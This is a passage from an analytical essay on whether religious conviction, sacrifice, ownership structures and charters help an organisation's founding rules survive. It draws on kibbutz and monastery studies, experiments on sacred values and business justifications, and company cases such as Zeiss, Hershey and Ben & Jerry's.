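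Experiments can test more directly whether sacrifice makes people cooperate. Ruffle and Sosis ran theirs on kibbutzim, Israeli communities whose members traditionally shared all income equally. Sixteen of the roughly 270 kibbutzim are religious, and the rest belong to the most secular part of Israeli society. They paired each player with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz for a game in which both drew on a shared resource, similar to the one Xygalatas ran in a temple.

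Religious men cooperated more than religious women, secular men or secular women. Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray together, and the whole difference came from men who went to synagogue every day, since religious men who went less often cooperated no more than religious women. Ruffle and Sosis also report that every group of kibbutz members cooperated more than city residents who had played the same game.

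Religious women share the men's beliefs, so the result counts against the idea that belief alone produces cooperation and suggests that repeating a costly practice in front of others matters more. But men were not randomly assigned to attend synagogue daily. Those who go may already be more dutiful, which would make them more generous in the game even if prayer had no effect.

Shaver and colleagues (2018), in *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups*, looked for a similar effect in 11 secular groups. Four were American fraternities, student societies known for painful or humiliating initiations. The fraternities imposed higher costs than ordinary social clubs, but their members trusted one another no more. Trust was also no higher in the fraternities that imposed higher costs than in the others. According to LEVYNA's *New research on costly rituals among university fraternities*, members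 of both kinds of club trusted one another more than classmates did. Trust therefore seemed to go with belonging to a club, regardless of the costs it imposed.

Shaver and colleagues suggest that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs. This fits what Ruffle and Sosis found about daily prayer, but Shaver and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing their result. Fraternities also differ from synagogues in that they concentrate much of what they demand of members in one initiation, and their members expect to leave when they graduate. Eleven groups are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

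Sacrifice without any sacred meaning has worked in the laboratory. *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* describes a game in which players could choose to join groups that reduced their earnings from money they kept. Joining can make sense because the reduction makes cheating less profitable. In an invented example without the reduction, four players have 10 tokens each. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and a token put in the common fund pays 0.4 to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 40 × 0.4 = 16. A player who keeps his tokens while the others contribute gets 10 + 30 × 0.4 = 22, so he gains 6 by cheating.

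Now suppose the group makes a kept token worth only 0.7. The cheat gets 7 + 12 = 19, and his gain falls to 3. Someone who intends to contribute everything loses nothing, but someone who intends to cheat would rather join a group without this rule. The sacrifice therefore keeps cheats out and gives the remaining members less reason to cheat. The players did cooperate more, although they had no shared ideology or identity. This result supports explanations based on commitment devices, but the players only had to keep the arrangement going for one session and never had to pass it on to successors.

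### Why some kibbutzim stopped sharing equally

The kibbutzim provide a test over generations. Young socialists from eastern Europe founded the first one, Degania, around 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. For decades almost all of them paid a surgeon and a dishwasher the same. From the late 1980s many reduced equal sharing slightly or abandoned it almost completely, while others kept it. In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Ran Abramitzky (2007) tries to explain why they differed by treating the kibbutz as a form of insurance. Young people with similar prospects agree to share their earnings before they know who will earn most. Later the most productive can get better pay in the city, and no contract can stop them from leaving. But members who leave give up any share of the common property, including the house they live in.

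A simplified version of his model, with invented figures, shows how common property holds the group together. Half the members could earn 120 a year outside and half could earn 60, so equal sharing gives everyone 90 from their work. Productive members stay if common property, such as factories and houses, provides each member with at least another 30 a year. If it provides 40, everyone gets 130 and nobody wants to leave. If a crisis cuts that to 20, everyone gets 110 and productive members begin to leave. The kibbutz can keep them by paying them 120 and the others 100, but then it no longer shares equally.

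In the 1980s, a government programme to stop inflation left kibbutzim in crisis. They became unexpectedly poorer, and some lost much more than others. New rules also stopped them from borrowing from one another, so each had to rely on its own wealth. More than a fifth of members left between 1983 and 1995, and those who left were more educated and skilled than those who stayed. Kibbutzim that were still wealthy lost fewer people and kept more equality. This is better evidence that wealth has these effects than a comparison of rich and poor kibbutzim in normal times, because the losses were unexpected and uneven.

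Kibbutzim with stronger socialist convictions also kept more equality, and those whose convictions had declined most kept less. But Abramitzky found that wealth explained more of the variation, and that ideology did not significantly affect how many people left. Members may sincerely believe in sharing and vote for it, yet the most productive will still leave if staying costs them enough. In his later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky also credits idealism and historical circumstances, along with the design of the kibbutz, for the success of equal sharing.

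Some of the kibbutzim that changed the rule still provided the security it was meant to give. In the early years malaria could keep as much as half the workforce in bed, and in a survey in the late 1960s members still ranked security among the main aims of kibbutz life. Many reformed kibbutzim still protected members against poverty, and Israelis call them "safety net" kibbutzim. Someone who thinks that rules should follow their reasons could see the reform as sensible, since members kept their protection against poverty and gave up the part of the insurance that was driving productive people away.

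Religion may help preserve equal sharing in kibbutzim partly by making them richer. Ruffle and Sosis cite evidence that religious kibbutzim have done better economically than secular ones, and suggest that the cooperation they measured helps explain this. If daily prayer makes men work harder for the group, the kibbutz could become rich enough to keep its members. In a study that compared only ideology and wealth, part of belief's effect would then appear as an effect of wealth.

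### Benedictine abbeys

Benedictine monks take vows for life and own nothing individually. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers every Benedictine abbey that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, which avoids survivorship bias, at least among abbeys that left a record. The 133 abbeys lasted 604 years on average. When the researchers ignored the years before 1000, left out temporary closures and counted reopened abbeys as new ones, the average was 463 years for 150 institutions.

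Rost and colleagues also sorted the 150 abbeys by how they ended. Of these, 17% still exist and 4% closed voluntarily. Outside forces closed 53%, mostly during the Reformation and when governments seized church property in the nineteenth century. The remaining 26% ended through failures of governance, including mismanagement, loss of control and conversion into collegiate churches, whose clergy could own property. Rost and colleagues consider this figure low and take it as evidence that the Benedictines governed well. They concede that excessive wealth and bad reputations may have contributed to some of the closures they blame on outsiders, so the share of internal failures could be higher.

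They credit both belief and control. A candidate lives in the abbey for a few months, then spends a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows before he can commit for life, and the community has to accept him. The full members elect the abbot and vote on important business. Monks from other abbeys inspect the house in what the order calls visitations. Because the abbeys inspect one another, this deals with Turgot's worry about who will inspect the inspectors. Inauen, Rost and colleagues (2010), in *Monastic Governance*, again attribute the abbeys' survival to the monks' own motivation and internal controls. Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (2014) studied 96 Catholic communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and in *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* they call visitations an important pillar of monastic government.

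Every abbey had both belief and control, so this evidence can't show that either one alone explains their survival. Separating the two effects would require abbeys without inspections, or secular bodies with the same elections and inspections. Rost and colleagues note that the last closure through mismanagement was in 1862, and take this as a sign that governance improved. But the seizures earlier that century had also left far fewer abbeys that could fail.

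An abbey can also survive after its monks stop following its rules. The monks' arrangements varied over the centuries from modest collective ownership to excessive private wealth, so an abbey that ignored the ban on property for a hundred years still counts as having survived. Rost and colleagues say that the Benedictines always returned to St Benedict's written Rule. Having a written text probably helped, because later monks could compare their lives with it, while a community that relied on custom might not have noticed how far it had moved. The abbeys that became collegiate churches permitted private ownership instead of returning to the Rule.

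### Members and employees

These studies give some support to the looser causal claim that rules are less likely to last without non-instrumental backing. Religious communes outlived secular ones in nearly every sample, and costly rules were associated with longer survival only in religious communes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers have usually measured how long a community lasted rather than how long it kept each rule, and because religious groups differed from secular ones in more than their reasons for having rules. The kibbutzim are evidence against the view that conviction is enough to preserve a rule, since loss of wealth weakened equal sharing even among committed socialists. They don't refute the strict claim that conviction is necessary, because nearly all of them began with a strong ideology.

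The results are even harder to apply to companies. People who stop believing in a commune's rules usually leave, so those who remain and vote are mostly believers. A company keeps paying its sceptics and may promote them. It could choose staff as carefully as an abbey chooses monks, but few applicants would accept more than four years of probation, and fewer would promise never to work elsewhere.

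The rule also burdens different people in a monastery than at the newspaper. Monks who vote to keep their poverty live in it themselves, and the prayer or abstinence that is hard on a member also shows the others that he is committed. When the newspaper refuses advertising, its owners lose the income, and they can sell the paper to someone who never cared about the rule. Refusing the money doesn't screen out uncommitted reporters either, unless the paper pays them less because of it.

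A company also cannot copy the kibbutz's hold on its members. An employee who leaves takes his skills and savings with him, and a departing executive may take a large block of shares. *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the abbey study, lists lifelong commitment among the limits of the monastic model, along with a tendency to groupthink and the danger of dictatorship. A firm that did bind its people this tightly would find it harder to hear from anyone who thought the rule had become a mistake.

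## Does a business case weaken a value? Experiments on trade-offs and incentives

Unlike a commune, a company keeps its sceptics, so managers have to win them over, and they often try to do so by showing that a rule pays. The newspaper's publisher might tell the staff that refusing advertising from companies the paper reports on brings in subscribers. This would persuade some who thought the rule quaint, but reporters who already believed in it might start to see it as a source of income. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on several parts of this problem, including what happens when someone puts a price on a value.

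### Anger at the price, and at thinking about it

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and a house, and nine that American law did not allow, such as votes and organs for transplant. The researchers' index of outrage combined several ratings, including how angry a deal made the student, how cruel or irrational the student thought anyone who would permit it was, and whether the student would want to avoid that person. On a seven-point scale, the forbidden deals averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either, so the outrage depended on belonging to a community that regarded things like votes and organs as not for sale.

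The researchers also measured what they called moral cleansing, in which people act to reaffirm a value after thinking about its violation. They asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of deals and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 for those who answered before seeing the list and 5.6 for those who answered after. The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the proposal, or to socialists, who objected even to many ordinary purchases.

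In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In half the versions, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to an equally sick six-year-old. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another. In the other half, Johnny's operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. The versions also differed in what Robert chose and in whether he decided easily or after long, difficult thought.

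Readers were angriest when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital (5.71). They also minded the thinking itself, since outrage was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he saved him after agonising over the million dollars. But when he had to choose between two sick children, readers thought better of him for taking his time (3.18 against 4.37).

This result suggests how conviction might reduce how often people review a rule. If the newspaper's staff would think less of directors for even discussing the carmaker's money, few directors will put it on the agenda. But this protects the rule only if the staff would find out and the directors care what they think. The readers in the experiment were judging a stranger in a short story, and they lost nothing by disapproving.

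Tetlock and colleagues point out that moral cleansing also has more than one possible explanation. People may have felt tainted by the forbidden deals and wanted to restore their good opinion of themselves. Or the list may have alerted them that some people wanted to make such deals, which would be a sensible reason to volunteer. The second explanation is more useful to an organisation, because it means that openly attacking a rule can lead people to defend it.

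### Describing the same deal differently

Tetlock found that people who want to make such a trade-off can often avoid the anger by describing it differently. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) gives the example of Bill Clinton's administration, which let major campaign donors spend a night in the White House's Lincoln bedroom. The public was outraged to learn of this, but the administration defended itself effectively by presenting the stays as favours between friends.

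The hospital story indicates how much the description of a trade-off could matter. Outrage at Robert averaged 5.41 when he kept the million dollars for the hospital, but 3.81 when he gave the liver to the other child. A real hospital could describe the same million dollars as equipment that would save other children, and the newspaper's publisher could describe the carmaker's money as the salaries of six reporters whose work the city needs. Such descriptions may be accurate, which makes them hard to resist. People who hold a rule sacred are well prepared to refuse money for breaking it, but much less prepared for a colleague who tells them that two of their values conflict.

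Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that most evidence of people's deference to sacred values comes from low-stakes settings. They say deference must decline as the stakes rise, since nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. People then use shadow pricing, in which their choices imply a price even if they refuse to name one. A hospital that pays $1 million for a child's operation but refuses to pay $5 million has put a limit on what it will spend to save a life. The paper treats such a value as only pseudo-sacred, but suggests that an attraction to moral absolutes may be essential to social cohesion.

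Their argument applies more directly to goals than to prohibitions. A hospital that tried to save everyone whatever the cost would run out of money, but a newspaper can always refuse a carmaker, because refusing requires no money in hand. At worst, refusal closes the paper. Directors who face that outcome, however, can say that they are choosing between independence and the survival of local journalism. That is a tragic trade-off, and readers of the hospital story approved of people who thought hard about such a choice. So a prohibition can stay absolute through many ordinary offers and still give way in a crisis, as Gauthier's calculating manager did.

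### Using a value without selling it

A publisher who praises a rule for its profits wants to keep the rule, not trade it for money. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) tested whether this kind of praise does harm. In seven studies with 2,785 participants, they examined what happens when people see someone use a value such as environmental protection, patriotism or diversity for gain.

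In the first six studies, participants who had seen a value used for self-interest regarded it as less sacred. In the third and fourth studies, they were also less willing to donate to causes connected with the value. In the seventh, they were less opposed than other participants to trading the value off.

Ruttan (2021) describes two of the experiments in a blog post. In one, people saw a message wishing them a happy Earth Day, either from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, or from a conservation group. Those who saw NASCAR's message had less respect for Earth Day afterwards. In the other, participants read a fictional report that many organisations had launched environmental campaigns to make a profit, and were then less likely to give to an environmental cause.

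The NASCAR comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. Motor racing burns a lot of fuel, so people may have found NASCAR's message hypocritical as well as self-interested. The conservation group's message might also have raised respect for Earth Day, which would produce the same gap even if NASCAR's message had no effect. The fictional report is closer to the publisher's case because it stated outright that the campaigns were for profit. But it covered many organisations, and a single employer's reasons might have less effect than a report that the practice is widespread.

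These findings seem to conflict with research on moral cleansing, in which contact with money made people defend a value more strongly. Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money* reports that Ruttan noticed the conflict as a doctoral student. The existing research implied that she should want to defend values that companies used for profit, but she felt that the companies were devaluing them.

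Ruttan and Nordgren attribute the difference to a lack of outrage. Someone who offers money for a vote proposes to trade away something sacred, and people respond by defending it. A company that celebrates the environment to sell tickets gives nothing up and may even do some good, so it provokes less anger, and without that anger people don't rally to the value. They also learn how other people treat the value, which psychologists call a descriptive norm. If everybody seems to use environmental protection to sell things, it starts to look like an ordinary commercial consideration.

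On this account, a business case is a bigger threat to the newspaper's rule than the carmaker's offer. The offer may unite the staff in defence of the rule. The publisher's speech about subscriptions gives them no reason to object, and the newest staff will learn from it that the rule exists for the sake of subscriptions.

But the effect may not extend to rules that require a large sacrifice. Ruttan told Ethical Systems that it might not appear where people could see an intense commitment behind a value. Her example is the clothing company Patagonia, which has told customers not to buy its jackets and offered to repair their old ones. She was stating an expectation, and her studies concerned much smaller gestures. If she is right, a newspaper that publicly turns away 6 million could mention its subscriptions without much harm. The danger would be greater in years when no advertiser made an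 offer and the staff heard the business case without seeing the sacrifice.

Ruttan also said that one of the first slides she shows her business students is about the returns on social responsibility. She feels she needs it to be taken seriously, although she knows from her own research that it is a problem. Managers who want money from a board are in a similar position, since companies have to satisfy their shareholders.

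### Money offered and money charged

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, along with Palestinian refugees and students, about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required participants to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some participants read the basic deal, others read it with money or another material benefit added, and a third group read it with a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up a sacred claim of its own.

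Among people who held the issue sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violent opposition, whereas a settler who thought of land as one interest among others should like the deal better with money added. The symbolic concession reduced both their anger and their support for violence, although it brought them no material gain. This fits the results on moral cleansing, and it means a rich advertiser who raises his offer may strengthen the resistance of those who think the paper's independence is not for sale.

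The participants were reporting what they would feel and support if such a deal were made, and a related experiment gives reason not to generalise from their answers. In a dissertation, *Violation of Sacredness and Violence*, Chen (2017) told participants about an attack on either a sacred site or a military one and asked how far they would support war in response. In the first study, whether the site was sacred made no difference. Both results could be right, because reading that a site is sacred to someone is very different from living on land that you believe God gave you.

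In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied how a fine affected an ordinary obligation, collecting children on time, at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where late parents kept a teacher waiting. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels (roughly $3) whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres almost doubled over the next few weeks, while the other four centres saw no such change. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but late arrivals did not fall back.

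The fine was a crude commitment device, and it seems to have failed because it replaced a stronger deterrent. Suppose a parent would pay up to 20 shekels to avoid the embarrassment of facing a teacher who has stayed late as a favour. He will then be late only when lateness is worth more than 20 shekels to him. If a 10-shekel fine turns the favour into a service, the embarrassment goes, and he will be late whenever it is worth more than 10. A fine of 50 would have kept him punctual, but only while it stayed in place, because he would no longer be embarrassed to be late.

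Gneezy and Rustichini offer a second explanation, in which parents' sense of obligation doesn't change. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they were often late. It might have expelled their child. Parents inferred from the 10-shekel fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended. A founder should be wary of any price if money crowds out a sense of obligation, but if the problem is that small penalties reveal weak enforcement, she can use penalties as long as they are large.

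The study is valuable because it recorded what parents did over 20 weeks, when punctuality was a real inconvenience. It covered only a few weeks after the fine ended, so it can't show whether the old habits would have returned once new families joined. Punctuality at a day-care centre is also a matter of courtesy, and nobody was outraged by a price on it. If the fine had applied to something sacred, people might have reacted as the settlers did.

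### What a reason tells the people it is about

*The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (2022), by Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan, examined how the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, justified diversity in public. About four in five made a business case, for example that diverse teams perform better, while very few appealed to fairness. The researchers then showed statements of both kinds to people whom diversity policies are meant to welcome, including LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and technology, and Black students. Those who read the business case expected to feel less at home in the company than those who read about fairness.

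A person who hears that an employer values her for her effect on profits can reasonably wonder, as in the erosion argument, what will happen if that effect disappears. The result concerns trust in an employer and doesn't show that anyone came to care less about diversity. It matters to lasting rules because an organisation depends on recruiting people who believe in them. If the newspaper advertises jobs by saying that independence is good for sales, applicants who would have defended the rule for its own sake may apply elsewhere.

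But a moral reason is not always more persuasive. McGraw and colleagues studied organisations that people expect to care for others, such as churches and drug companies. They first confirmed this expectation with 20 people, who all thought a church should work on cooperative principles. Only 15% thought so of a credit union, a bank owned by its customers. Another 32 students then rated nine ways of attracting members. Rebranding with a consultant's help scored 5.53 for the credit union but 3.47 for the church, while free child care scored about the same for both.

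In a follow-up, 53 students were more bothered by a church that considered rebranding than by one that considered child care (4.21 versus 2.21 on a seven-point scale), a large difference of 1.18 standard deviations. They were also less willing to join the rebranding church, by 0.58 standard deviations, and how much the plan bothered them statistically accounted for this gap. But child care is also more useful to parents than a new logo, so the plans differed in more than how commercial they were.

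McGraw and colleagues also tested ways of justifying commercial tactics. Explaining a tactic as care for the community worked well when people weren't paying close attention to the organisation's motives, or when the organisation was selling something they needed. When people were alert to attempts to persuade them, that explanation became less effective than a plainly commercial one. A publisher addressing suspicious reporters might therefore do less damage by admitting that the rule makes money than by appealing to democracy. The studies measured how customers reacted to a justification, but did not test whether the value behind it lasted.

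People can also hold both kinds of reason at once. Billet et al. (2024), in *Political common ground on preserving nature*, asked 1,544 liberals and conservatives why nature is worth preserving. Both sides most often cited human survival, moral obligations to future generations and nature's beauty. In a second study of 796 people, a sense of responsibility to nature and nature's practical benefits emerged as separate motives. The survey can't show whether the moral reason would be stronger in people who had never heard the practical one.

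### A board that hears the business case for years

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of a single message, in people with no connection to the organisation. Employees, however, hear a justification repeatedly, from someone who can promote them. Repetition might strengthen the effect; Ruttan thinks people who constantly see empty corporate statements become cynical. Or the effect might fade by the next morning, as employees return to colleagues who care about the rule. The experiments are therefore good evidence of the direction of the risk, but not of its size over thirty years.

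Whether a business case is worth the risk of weakening a value depends on how many people in the organisation believe in the rule. Imagine a newspaper board of ten, where six votes can repeal the advertising rule. Four directors think the rule is right in itself, and the other six see no point in it. Without a business case, the six will repeal it at the next meeting, so making one can only help. If the publisher persuades three of them that the rule brings in subscribers, it stays for as long as they believe this.

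Now suppose that five directors believe in the rule and five don't. The believers can block repeal without the publisher's figures, but she presents them every year to improve the mood. Over a decade, one believer comes to think of the rule mainly as a way of selling papers. When subscriptions stop depending on the rule, that director casts the sixth vote for repeal.

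## Do ownership and charters keep a founder's rule? Evidence from companies

The newspaper's publisher lost her rule because six directors had the power to repeal it. Some founders of real companies have tried to keep that power from their successors by giving the shares to a foundation or writing protections into the terms of a sale. Others have relied on their children. Five well-known cases show how such arrangements last or fail. They can't show how often, because famous companies aren't a representative sample, but economists have also studied hundreds of foundation-owned firms together.

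### The Carl Zeiss Foundation

Carl Zeiss made microscopes in the German town of Jena, and the physicist Ernst Abbe was his partner. In 1889, a year after Zeiss died, Abbe created a foundation. In 1891 he gave it his share of the optical works and of the Jena glassworks, now called Schott, so that no private owner would have the firms again. According to Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Statute*, Abbe's statute of 1896 had 122 paragraphs, and every employee received a copy. It covered working hours, leave, pensions and health insurance, and gave the workers a committee to advise the board. It also capped the highest salaries at ten times the average earnings of the firm's established workers.

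The yearly cost is hard to estimate. The foundation can't sell a stake to pay for a new factory, and the firms can't use the money it spends on science. Abbe's reasons were partly practical. According to ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019), the division of Joseph von Fraunhofer's estate had ruined his optical institute in Munich, and Abbe wanted to prevent the same thing happening to Zeiss. But he also wanted to give employees security and to pay for research, and he thought the firms ought to serve those ends.

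Under the current statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2021), the foundation may not sell its shares in either company, and nobody else may hold any. Only the ministers responsible for universities in the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia can amend the statute, and both must sign the change. The heads of the two companies can contest an amendment, and one paragraph sets out principles that nobody may alter. Unlike shareholders voting on a charter, the ministers would make no money from a sale.

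The greatest pressure came from a government, against which a statute gives little protection. The authorities in Soviet-occupied Jena expropriated both firms in 1948. The foundation moved its legal seat to Heidenheim in West Germany, and the firms started again nearby and in Mainz. For about a decade, the firms' own managing boards exercised the foundation's rights over them, so the managers were supervising themselves and had an unusually good opportunity to drop Abbe's rules. Instead, in 1959, they handed supervision to Baden-Württemberg's ministry of education. They may have acted out of loyalty or on legal advice, but no outside body had been enforcing the statute until then.

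The foundation thoroughly rewrote the statute for a reform that took effect in 2004. Until then, according to Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure*, the two firms were legally part of the foundation. The reform made them joint-stock companies with the foundation as their only shareholder. The new text contains the ban on selling the shares, support for science, a section on employees, and the intention that both firms should continue in perpetuity. Other parts had lost their purpose before the reform. For example, Abbe's rules on worker representation became obsolete once German law required something similar of every employer, which is how a rule should end according to the third position.

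The evidence doesn't show that the cap on top pay survived the reform. The foundation's summary of the reform doesn't mention it, and in a German joint-stock company the supervisory board sets the executives' pay. The cap restrained the firms' executives, who could complain each time they failed to hire someone, while the ban on selling shares rarely hindered them and protected them from takeover.

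### Quaker gun-makers and chocolate-makers

Quakers oppose war on religious grounds, and so objected to members who made or sold weapons. Samuel Galton, a Birmingham Quaker, came from a family of gun-makers and had been a partner in the business since 1776. According to Revolutionary Players' *A Portrait of Samuel Galton jnr*, the local Quakers began to question the business only in 1790, when war was threatening, and in 1792 they criticised the family's part in the slave trade. Britain went to war with France in February 1793, and three generations of Galtons helped supply it with guns until Waterloo, according to History West Midlands' *The Galton Family*. Obeying the rule would have meant giving up the trade when it was most profitable.

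The Society owned no part of the firm and could only disown Galton. In a printed letter of 1795 he accused his critics of inconsistency, arguing that anyone who used sugar, rum, tobacco or cotton promoted slavery more directly than a gun-seller promoted war. Revolutionary Players' *Commerce, Slavery and Anti-slavery* records that the Society still disowned him on 10 August 1796, though *The Ancestry of Francis Galton* gives the year as 1795.

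He lost his part in the Society's business meetings but kept attending worship. Local minutes suggest that he also kept giving money to the Quaker school at Ackworth, according to Central England Quakers' *From the Archives* (2018). He ran the gun business with his son until 1804, when he retired from it and founded a bank, and he left £300,000 when he died in 1832. The Friends kept their rule by excluding the man who broke it, much as communes lost members who stopped believing, but his business went on making guns.

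The Quaker chocolate-makers ran their businesses according to their consciences for longer. During the Boer War, Queen Victoria ordered tins of chocolate for her troops, and the Cadbury, Rowntree and Fry firms supplied them but declined to profit from the order. George Cadbury in Birmingham and Joseph Rowntree in York treated their workers' welfare as a religious duty, providing pensions and building villages with decent houses. This cost them part of the profit every year, and they could keep doing it because relatives of the same faith owned the shares.

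That protection weakened as the firms raised capital and the families grew. Cadbury sold shares to the public and in 1969 merged with Schweppes, a soft-drinks company. Joseph Rowntree had put much of his fortune into three trusts in 1904, but by 1988 they held too few of the company's shares to stop the Swiss food company Nestlé from buying it. In 2010 the American company Kraft bought Cadbury after saying it expected to keep open a factory near Bristol that Cadbury had planned to close. Days after taking control, Kraft announced it would close the factory after all, and the Takeover Panel, which polices bids for British companies, censured Kraft.

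The founders' purposes lasted longer in bodies that no longer depended on the chocolate companies. Rowntree's trusts still pay for social research and reform. George Cadbury placed his village, Bournville, under a separate trust in 1900, so a buyer of the chocolate company could acquire its brands and factories without gaining any power over the village. The estate still has no pub, as he wished.

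### Hershey

Milton Hershey, an American chocolate-maker with no children, gave his fortune to a school. A 1909 deed obliges the Hershey Trust to support the Milton Hershey School, for children from low-income families, and not the company's other shareholders (Fortune, 2016). The people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, had also come to rely on the trust keeping control of the company. In 2002 the trust held 31% of the common shares and 77% of the votes, and the company employed about 6,200 people in the town (Convenience Store News, *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*).

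Because the trust kept control, more than half of its $5.4 billion endowment depended on one company (Just Food), and if chocolate sales collapsed, the school's income would too. Education Week (2002) reported that in July 2002 the trust announced it was exploring a sale to comply with its legal duty to diversify. By then it was keeping control mostly out of custom, and the reason to sell was to protect the children at the school. The trustees were weighing the founder's company against the founder's school, which is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one.

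Former pupils and residents protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who oversees charities on the public's behalf, asked a court to stop the sale, arguing that it could devastate the town. He was also running for governor that year. Judge Warren Morgan issued a temporary injunction. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered about $12 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury together offered about $10 billion. The trust's board then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale.

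It isn't certain that the court stopped the sale. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*, the trust's chief executive, Robert Vowler, said that the attorney general's case was "in the back of people's minds" but that the decision was financial. Wrigley's offer was partly in its own shares, which would not have spread the risk as the board wanted, and the cash offer was too low. But a board that wanted a reason to give in to an injunction would probably have said the same.

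According to PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*, Judge Morgan wrote that the trustees were no longer interested in carrying on the charitable message for which the trust existed. He ordered them to give the attorney general prompt notice of any future plan to sell control. They had also promised in writing not to sell without the court's approval, so the failed attempt left stronger safeguards against a sale than before.

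Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, based on how the company's market value changed when the trust put it up for sale and then withdrew it. The trust held 31% of the shares, so its part of that loss would be about $840 million, or roughly $650,000 for each of the school's 1,300 pupils. The estimate depends on investors having correctly judged the likely sale price, and it leaves out the harm a sale would have done to the town. But the attorney general's job was to protect the charity, whose beneficiaries were the pupils, not the factory workers.

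The company that bought Cadbury from scattered shareholders later failed to buy Hershey, a similar business where a trust held most of the votes. Kraft split in two in 2012, and the half that kept Cadbury took the name Mondelez. In 2016 Mondelez bid for Hershey, which refused, and Mondelez gave up. The trust was facing investigations at the time and had lost several members, but a bidder still needed its consent. A historian of the company told Fortune that the turmoil might make the trust less resolute.

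### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream company that campaigned on social and political questions. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission and integrity. Unilever so accepted that the business might give up sales, or take up a cause that angered customers, for reasons Unilever did not share.

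The costs became obvious in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank because sales there conflicted with its values. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever transferred the brand's rights in Israel to Avi Zinger, a local businessman, so that sales could continue. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued its parent company to prevent this, arguing that the founders had insisted on explicit protections in 2000. The court declined to stop the transfer, and the two sides settled that December.

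The dispute resumed in 2024, when the independent board accused Unilever of silencing Ben & Jerry's on political questions, including the war in Gaza. At the end of 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum, and kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum set a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January 2026 six of the board's eight members had gone and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever. Magnum says that the directors had become ineligible and that the contract allowed its actions.

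The charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the lawsuit after the company stopped paying money approved under the original agreement (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and left Magnum as the main defendant. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) explains that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the ice-cream company's behalf. Disputes about payments and about control of the board are still before the court. Meanwhile, Cohen has been running a public campaign called "Free Ben & Jerry's" (Fortune, 2026).

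The directors could lose on most of their claims without the court deciding that Magnum had respected the mission. The 2000 agreement gave authority to a board but left the owner enough control over the company, and apparently over who sat on the board, to make that authority hard to use. Schelling worried that the two parties to a commitment might agree to cancel it. In this case, the owner seems instead to have changed the board.

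### Chick-fil-A

The American restaurant chain Chick-fil-A closes on Sundays. Truett Cathy began the practice in 1946 at his first restaurant. "Closing our business on Sunday, the Lord's Day, is our way of honoring God," he wrote in a book that Entrepreneur quotes.

Newspapers often repeat that closing on Sundays costs Chick-fil-A more than $1 billion a year in sales. The figure comes from 24/7 Wall St. (2019), which supposed that McDonald's might make 15% of its sales on Sundays and applied a similar pattern to Chick-fil-A to get "at least $1.2 billion". McDonald's doesn't publish its Sunday share. A direct calculation gives more: Chick-fil-A's restaurants took $10.46 billion in 2018 over six days a week, so a Sunday as busy as the average open day would have added about $1.7 billion.

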